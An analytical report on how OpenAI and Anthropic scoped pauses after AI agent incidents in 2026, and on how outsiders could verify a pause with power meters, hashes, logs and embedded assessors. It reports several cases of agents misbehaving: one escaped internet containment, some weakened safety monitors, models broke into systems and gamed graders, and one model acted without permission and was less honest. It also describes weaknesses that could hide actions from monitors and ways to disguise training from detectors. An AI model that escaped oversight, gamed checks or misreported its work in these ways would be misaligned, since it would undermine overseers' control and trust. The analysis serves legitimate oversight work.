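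In an incident report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI called the episode "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. OpenAI still treated it as an important signal because it was the first such incident since the company strengthened its defences.

OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, but the automatic shutdown failed. Responders stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which was about two hours later than allowed by the 30-minute rule OpenAI had adopted in August.

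OpenAI explained the pause by referring to its safety case, which depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The model could reach the internet, and although monitoring worked as expected, detection did little good while the run continued.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system further to look for other gaps.

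A fault in one training run also stopped evaluation and inference because they relied on the same kind of containment. A model with tools could use the gap in containment whether or not it was still being trained. Suppose one task in 5,000 leads a model to look for a way out. If OpenAI had frozen the weights and run 100,000 evaluation tasks in the same environment, it should have expected about 20 attempts.

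Text-only inference was outside the announced scope. A model without tools can't contact a DNS server, so it couldn't have used this gap.

OpenAI's sentence leaves it unclear whether the pause covered all training. If "with tool-use" applies to everything in the list, pretraining could have continued, since it uses no tools. Many headlines reported a pause on training in general. But The Tribune reported that when OpenAI resumed on October 1, it named "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", which would fit a pause that never covered pretraining.

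"Internal inference" is also ambiguous. It could cover only the models that researchers run in sandboxes, or also the coding agents that engineers use on real systems. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, took it to mean internal use.

The words "defined broadly" make the wider reading more likely. So does the failure of the automatic shutdown, because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and intervention when staff use a model for practical work. The leak in the research sandbox would on its own be a weak reason to stop coding agents that already have some internet access by design. The notice about resuming mentioned only internal inference, so customers could presumably keep using the released version of Astra throughout.

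### How long the September pause lasted

OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1. But it decided on the wider pause after stopping the first run, and it published its incident report on September 25, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The wider pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days. Singh dates the escape to September 2, apparently a misprint, which would make the pause seem about a month long.

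To end the pause, OpenAI had to run some of the models it had paused. It used teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, to look for weaknesses in its research environments. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that these tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. For scale, 300 billion tokens would equal 30 million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Some of the testing may have taken place after October 1.

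During OpenAI's pause on tool-using inference, agents used tools on a huge scale to attack isolated copies of the company's infrastructure. This exception is easy to defend, because the copies were isolated and the findings helped OpenAI decide whether it could resume. But OpenAI's original wording mentioned further attacks on the system only as a condition for ending the pause, and didn't specify which models could carry them out or under what restrictions.

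OpenAI had kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. During the tests, its agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services", Business Standard reported. They found no route to the internet that a model could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. A route that is harder to exploit may still exist, and a more capable model might find it.

### Training without the live internet

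On October 23 OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet. The model that escaped in September was already supposed to be offline, though some headlines presented the announcement as a response to that escape. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had removed live access and built an offline copy of the web before the escape. The pause gave it time to strengthen that arrangement.

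The company also made large-scale attacks by its own models part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead. It has set aside substantial computation to keep looking for weaknesses between those decisions.

The offline rule covers training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget. It doesn't cover employees' later use of a model for practical work. OpenAI intends to keep the rule until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't specified what those safeguards would have to achieve.

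Even in the research stage, the separation from the internet is incomplete, because researchers need outside connections to run and monitor their experiments. Before the announcement, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argued that full separation would practically require research teams to live inside the data centres, "in Iowa or wherever else in the world", according to Clubic. He doubted the safety benefit would justify the burden on one company acting alone.

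According to InfoCom, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that the company can't simply unplug the models because thousands of researchers build, change and test training environments that need many different tools.

As a compromise, OpenAI lets researchers control experiments remotely but limits the models to the offline web. This avoids most of the drawbacks that worried Adler. But it keeps some of the connections in which OpenAI's own agents found flaws, so it depends on continuous testing.

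OpenAI restarted RL and internal inference on the same day, but the tests it had just run were far more informative about RL. They showed how well the research environment could contain a model, but provided much less evidence about how an agent would behave with legitimate access to the company's code.

In early October, agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during coding work. They were running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, according to Clubic. They didn't need a gap in the network, because they had treated ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. A developer that resumes RL and internal use together should therefore test each separately, for example with an attack on the sandbox for RL and a trial on copies of real engineering tasks for internal use.

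### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused selected activities rather than all tool use by its best models. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, it halted outside firms' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment combines a task, the tools the model can use and the grader that scores the result.

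Anthropic resumed its internal cyber evaluations after adding a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. Automated checks of recent internal evaluations had found no model breaking out of a sandbox to reach outside resources, although models had used various misconfigurations.

The outside firms had to agree to new practices before they could resume:

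- They must let the model attack the sandbox under close supervision, before the real test and without internet access.
- They should confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- They should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.

The new instructions address a specific cause of the incidents, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

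It is harder to tell how much RL stopped. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", but that some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. This could mean that most RL had stopped, or that only a small part had stopped and most of that part had restarted. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described a temporary pause of "some" training.

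Anthropic had reason to pause environments one by one, because it had found that badly designed ones, which reward cheating or can't be solved honestly, contribute a disproportionate share of misbehaviour. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

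A pause of this kind only works if the developer can identify the faulty environments. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments may have stayed in use during the summer pause.

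Anthropic announced more monitoring of internal agents but no pause in their use, so employees apparently kept using Claude. The company argued that its internal security hadn't contributed to the July incidents, because an outside firm had left the test machines connected. The models in those tests also ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

This supports continued use of Claude with safeguards, but Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and an employee's agent could have the same tendencies. In a later analysis, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe. It could reasonably have restricted the agents with the widest access until better tests were ready, while leaving ordinary coding assistance running.

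In April, Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had paused most new features. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security. The company was worried partly because its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional controls. It strengthened those controls and kept using the agents.

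### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Separately from the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. It sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi.

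OpenAI plans to do more RL on the same base model, the checkpoint from which post-training starts. This would discard the faulty behaviour learned in post-training and keep the expensive pretraining. The plan makes sense if the faults came from RL, but they could return if they were already present in the base model.

Both companies also went back to earlier weights, or started again, in other cases:

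- **Anthropic in February:** It discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its graders, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the problem appeared.
- **OpenAI in September:** It refused to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, even though the grader had correctly penalised the behaviour. It planned a fresh run with better alignment training.

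It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's employees kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation. OpenAI's published process normally requires an Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed that evaluation and never reached staff, or it may have passed, reached some of them, and then failed a stricter test for release.

The September pause doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training it had paused. If the pause on tool use covered the same models, it didn't apply to GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI cited the training pause and the cancelled release as examples of how it was pacing its work, but its summary of those decisions didn't cover what staff could do with the model.

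Internal use deserved a separate decision because engineers rely on an agent's account of what it changed, and an agent that exceeds its permissions can do more damage inside a company's network than in a customer's chat window. OpenAI could reasonably have kept the model in a sandbox to study why it had become less honest, but it would need a much stronger argument for letting the model edit shared code.

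### The scope of each decision

| Activity | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, July–August | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large RL runs | Two-week pause on models meant for release; largest run held until August 28 | Stopped for the most capable models | Stopped in higher-risk environments | More RL planned from the same base model |
| Smaller runs | Mostly continued, perhaps after the two-week pause; some still held on September 1 | Stopped for the most capable models if they used tools | Stopped in higher-risk environments | No limit announced |
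| Evaluations | Continued under new controls; many on Astra had to wait | Stopped for the most capable models, except attacks on the sandbox | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models stopped | Led to the cancellation |
| Inference with tools | Stopped first in research clusters, then restored job by job | Stopped for the most capable models; probably included staff use | Continued, with more monitoring | Not disclosed |
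| Inference without tools | Outside the stated scope | Outside the stated scope | No pause announced | Not disclosed |
| Release | Astra delayed; existing products continued | Existing products presumably continued | No general pause announced | Cancelled |

The companies mostly stopped whatever they blamed for the problem. In September, OpenAI blamed its network controls, so it stopped the work that depended on them. Anthropic blamed an outside firm's test machines and some of its own training tasks, so it focused on those. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI blamed the model and withheld it from customers.

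A limited pause avoids stopping harmless work, but the developer has to choose its scope before it has finished investigating. Anthropic was still analysing its models' reasoning when most of its RL resumed. In July, OpenAI handled the uncertainty better by stopping a broad class of jobs at once and then letting them resume one by one. In September, it paused one run first and widened the pause later, which could have left other models exposed to the same gap for several days.

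None of the announced pauses specifically covered text-only inference. That omission was reasonable because the incidents that prompted the pauses involved models acting through tools. It would be a poor choice for a pause over misuse by insiders or unreliable research, because a model can help design a weapon or invent a result without tools.

Tool use is also why the developers treated some running checkpoints differently from others. Earlier in the year, OpenAI temporarily withdrew its long-horizon model from internal use because the failures had occurred there. In the larger pauses, staff use mattered mainly when it shared tools, networks or safeguards with the work that had gone wrong.

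### Criticism of the pauses

*Anthropic has some alignment problems* calls Anthropic's pause on cyber evaluations relatively minor and its RL pause more important, but apparently smaller than OpenAI's. The article also argues that blocking an escape attempt isn't enough and that a person has to look into it. Anthropic's classifier does alert a person, so the protection depends on whether that person investigates properly and can keep the model out of use.

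In response to the broader complaint, Anthropic says that one company's decisions can't control the pace of the whole field. It distinguishes putting safety before speed within a company from coordination among companies, and supports a lawful and verifiable system for coordination. This is a fair reason not to expect one company to halt all its research, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic left a particular internal use running, which it could have restricted without its competitors' help.

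OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But most of the chips freed by its restrictions on Astra moved to other models, so its research as a whole lost little computing power. That is reasonable for a pause meant to make Astra safer, though it would disappoint anyone who hoped the pause would slow AI research.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wanted a much longer stop and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards approved by a third party. He also challenged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

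Uthmeier's request had an advantage over OpenAI's own pauses, because an outsider would decide when the safeguards were good enough. But the word "development" could again leave it unclear whether internal use was covered. If it meant only training, OpenAI's engineers could keep using every existing checkpoint while the company waited for approval. Thezvi doubted that the attorney general had distinguished the different issues, and was unsure whether the lawsuit had merit.

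OpenAI may also have resumed training too early in October. METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and its wider review was still under way.

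Altman acknowledged that disclosure had been slower than the company wanted. He said the company had to examine petabytes of agent logs and work with affected organisations, some of which would decide whether to reveal flaws in their own systems. These are good reasons for a public account to take time. A developer can resume before publishing everything, but it should first know whether the same fault could recur.

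The GPT-6.1 Astra decision raises a different doubt, because it may have been good for business. Altman said on CNBC that cancelling a model that wouldn't be good for users was a normal part of business. If customers would have disliked a less honest agent, the cancellation is weak evidence that OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model that customers wanted. The delay to Astra is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI still intended to sell that model.

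Thezvi welcomed the cancellation and thought releases had become too frequent. He suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, could respond by delaying its next major models until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Legal concerns kept him from asking for a formal commitment. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

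His proposal would give customers fewer upgrades and could reduce the pressure on OpenAI to release its own. But like Musk's suggestion to withhold new capabilities from the public, it would let the company's staff keep using the withheld models for research.

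## How outsiders can check what a pause covers

The companies that paused work in 2026 published little that outsiders could use to check what they had stopped. OpenAI ended its September pause on October 1 but didn't disclose this until October 23, The Straits Times reported. For those three weeks, the public couldn't tell whether the pause was still in force.

From outside, a company that has stopped training but runs its checkpoints heavily can look much like one that is still training. Both keep their data centres busy, and both may go months without releasing a model. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models used most of the freed chips, so the company's electricity bill would hardly have changed.

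### Counting operations

Some proposals would use the chips themselves to supply part of the evidence. One of them, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), describes compute accounting, in which meters on a chip record how much work it does, for example by counting clock cycles. Workload classification identifies the kind of work. Detailed workload verification lets a company prove a specific fact about a job without handing over its code or data.

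Outsiders can use compute accounting to detect a false claim about a pause if the company also reports how many tokens its models processed. Suppose a company says it did only inference last month, processing 10 trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that should take 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the meters recorded 2.6 × 10²⁴, the company has to explain the other 6 × 10²³. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train the model on a trillion tokens, the same number as in the earlier estimate for all of Beam's RL.

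The excess could also have an innocent cause, because the rule of 2 operations underestimates the computation needed for the very long inputs that coding agents often have. If the estimate was 30% too low, that error would account for the whole excess. Totals are therefore better at ruling out a large hidden pretraining run than a short RL run.

### Power and network traffic

When thousands of chips train one model together, their power use also rises and falls about once a second. The chips compute for a moment, then draw less power while they exchange the adjustments each has worked out for the model's weights. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a power meter for a whole data centre could detect this cycle. Their program follows the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. It caught at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had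 tried to hide, with a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without such a run. Two readings a second are enough, so the meter can be fairly basic.

An operator can obscure the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of these runs within a day. The disguise also meant that a small test model needed 93% more computation to learn as much. However, all the power data came from simulations. A large energy store between the chips and the meter could also remove the rhythm completely from the meter's readings.

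Other researchers have measured real chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 unrelated programs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Both teams then tried to fool their own classifiers. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed a lot of inference with occasional LoRA fine-tuning, which takes little compute because it updates only a small set of added weights.

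| Study | Undisguised work | Hardest disguises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | Caught 43–87% of the time | A company could forge the readings unless the hardware prevents it |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One chip, and only fine-tuning of existing models |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs caught | 87% of runs caught within a day | Simulated data |

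Even with the best of these figures, a classifier would raise many false alarms in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If 100,000 chips did nothing but inference, it would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. A verifier would have to look for groups of chips that the classifier repeatedly flags together.

Traffic between chips would help with this. The same classifier learned to recognise the traffic produced when several chips train one large model, and it detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training. But the test machines had no more than eight chips each.

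An outside verifier could also record the traffic directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a system of tamper-evident taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips, including the programs they run. Taps on individual chips would be very difficult to install, partly because the traffic reaches terabytes a second. Taps on the links between servers, which carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second, are more practical, but they would miss whatever happens inside a server.

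### Why reinforcement learning is harder to identify

These methods work best on pretraining, in which nearly all the chips do the same thing at the same time. In RL, most of the chips run the model. The system in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses a small group of machines to update the weights and a larger group to produce rollouts. In Olmo 3's RL, the trainer used at most 13% of the energy. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected hidden runs that made up as little as 20% of the load, but they didn't test smaller shares or training in which the chips aren't synchronized.

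The same paper acknowledges that bulk evaluation can have a rhythm similar to training, so a company that had honestly switched from training to testing might set off the alarm. The alarm might also miss a company that had switched from pretraining to RL.

Rollouts differ from ordinary use of a model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that customers' requests arrive unpredictably, whereas an RL trainer chooses the tasks, launches them in batches and often asks for several attempts at each. But an evaluation can follow the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another difference: developers who speed up inference for RL must check that they haven't changed the distribution of the model's outputs, because the training calculation assumes that the rollouts came from the model in training. An inspector could find those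 checks by examining the software, but not by measuring power use.

The most reliable sign of RL is that the inference servers keep receiving new weights, whereas a server that runs one checkpoint for coding or testing can load the weights once and keep them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching for changes to the weights in a chip's memory, and estimates that this could be feasible in under three years. It also considers limiting the bandwidth between machines, but the limits would have to be very tight to stop RL. For a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, each delivery of weights would be about 64 gigabytes, unless the company sent only the changes. At 0.1 gigabytes a second, sending the full weights would take about 11 minutes, which would slow an RL run without preventing it.

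A company could even carry out most of RL during a pause without changing any weights. It could run the tasks, grade and save the attempts, and train on them after the pause. The saved attempts would become less useful for RL as the model moved away from the checkpoint that produced them, but the successful ones could still serve as worked examples. No method of detecting training would catch this, because no training would have taken place, so the company would have to rule it out explicitly.

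*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for governance as developers gain more from fine-tuning and from running models for longer. For a pause on RL, a detector that distinguishes training from inference is already a poor substitute for evidence about the weights.

### Checkpoint fingerprints and logs

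A company could provide that evidence with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight would change it. On the day the pause began, the company would hash its recent checkpoints and give an outsider the list of hashes. An inspector could later choose inference servers at random, hash the weights loaded on them and check for matches on the list. A match would show that the server was running weights from before the pause. File dates are much weaker evidence, because anyone who controls the machines can alter them. Companies often convert weights to a more compact format before running them, so the list should include hashes of those versions too.

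Suppose a company has 1,000 inference servers and secretly uses 20 of them for RL. A random check of 50 servers has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and a check of 200 has about a 99% chance. But an inspector can't choose servers that the company has left off the inventory, though power meters could help find them.

A job log would cover the time between inspections. OpenAI is well placed to keep one, because every research job now needs permission from Control Room to use a model. But OpenAI controls that system, and its agents have falsified transcripts before. If the company sent a hash of the log to an outsider every hour, neither staff nor models could rewrite an old entry unnoticed, though they could still keep something out of the log from the start.

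*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture traffic through taps, so that parties who don't trust each other could check it later. The device would make omissions harder, but it is only a schematic design so far.

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider could do some of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that providers classify their customers' workloads, most simply by the type and number of chips each customer has. Classifying by chips wouldn't distinguish RL from heavy internal use, because the same machines can do both. A provider may also be reluctant to report one of its largest customers.

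### Assessors inside the companies

Much of this research assumes that the operator is trying to cheat, as a country might under a treaty. For a voluntary pause, trusted outsiders could simply inspect the company's records and question its staff. Access to a model would not be enough. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has given outside testers early checkpoints before release, some with fewer safeguards. Those testers could measure what a checkpoint could do, but they couldn't tell whether the company was still training it.

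Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing this kind of inspection. Amodei pledged in September to embed evaluators, and on October 15 the company announced that six METR researchers had employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

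METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). No other assessor has these terms yet. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

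METR could probably use this access to check a pause, although Anthropic hasn't publicly given it that task. Anthropic treats information about its computing and training as commercially sensitive, so the job records might stay secret. METR could still state that it had inspected them and found no training of the named models.

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 are more limited. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task. The table uses the terms thezvi sets out, and its last column is an inference from them.

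| Assessor | Task | Limits | Possible use in checking a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards in training, testing or internal use | Six people for four months | Records of internal use, if the pause falls within an agreed period |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run in the first phase; a review of monitors is still under discussion | Checkpoints and rollouts from that run |
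| Goodfire | Model internals, to find and correct faults in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Some sight of training runs, but no duty to report on a pause |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment evaluations after training | Six weeks at first; can't publish results on internal-only models | Very little |

Apollo's agreement is the most relevant to a running checkpoint. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the agreement covers only agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is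 unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that one team had kept training during a pause. If Apollo couldn't get records to confirm this and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

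Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Thezvi argues that the assessment agreements don't do this, because they are short pilots that exclude access to Slack and limit whom the assessors can talk to. He also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious omission for checking a pause, because a pause is one of those commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher he quotes, remembers outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

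OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. AI companies also worry that assessors could take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This worry is a good reason to restrict access to source code, but a weak reason to withhold a list of which jobs ran on which days.

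OpenAI had outside reviewers on its premises during its summer pause. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for a pilot review from July 21 to August 11. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The pilot reviewed the monitoring system, so it doesn't confirm that the paused work had stopped.

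### What a checkable announcement would contain

An assessor can't confirm a pause without knowing exactly what the company claims to have stopped. OpenAI's September wording left it unclear whether pretraining and engineers' coding agents were included. A checkable announcement from an invented company might contain the following:

| Item | Example | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
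| Models | Model X, all its checkpoints, and every model trained from them | Compare hashes of the weights on randomly chosen servers |
| Activities | No pretraining, RL or fine-tuning, and no saving of rollouts for later training. Evaluation continues, and 300 engineers can still use checkpoint 31 for coding | Compare job records with power use and network traffic |
| Tools | Coding agents can edit code but can't publish it. Evaluations have no internet access. Attacks on the sandbox can continue on isolated machines | Inspect permissions and network logs, and try a forbidden action |
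| Start | The order went out at 14:00 UTC on March 3, and the last job stopped at 16:20 | Check the times against log hashes held outside the company |
| Conditions for restarting | The network gap is closed, 10,000 escape attempts have failed, and an alert stops a run within five minutes | Examine the results and repeat some of the tests |
| Confirmation | A named assessor can see all job records and will publish its findings by March 10, without the company's approval | Publish the terms of access and any redactions |

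A pause announcement should list internal use separately, because the 2026 announcements were least clear about it. The company should also announce each change in scope. In July OpenAI let jobs resume one by one, so a list from the first day would soon have been wrong. Publishing the end date within a day or so would avoid a repeat of the three weeks in October.

Publishing so much detail could show attackers where a gap is or tell rivals about an unreleased model. Staff would also have to write the announcement during an emergency. A company should therefore stop the work first, then publish a short notice and give the sensitive details only to the assessor.

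A stricter standard might also discourage companies from announcing voluntary pauses, or from pausing at all. Agreeing on the assessor's access in advance would reduce that risk, because the company wouldn't have to negotiate it during an incident. Legally required audits won't provide an outside check soon, since the first ones, in Illinois, don't start until 2028.

The assessor should also publish what it couldn't check. If it inspected two of the company's own data centres but not the chips the company rents elsewhere, it should report only that it found no training of the named models in those two.
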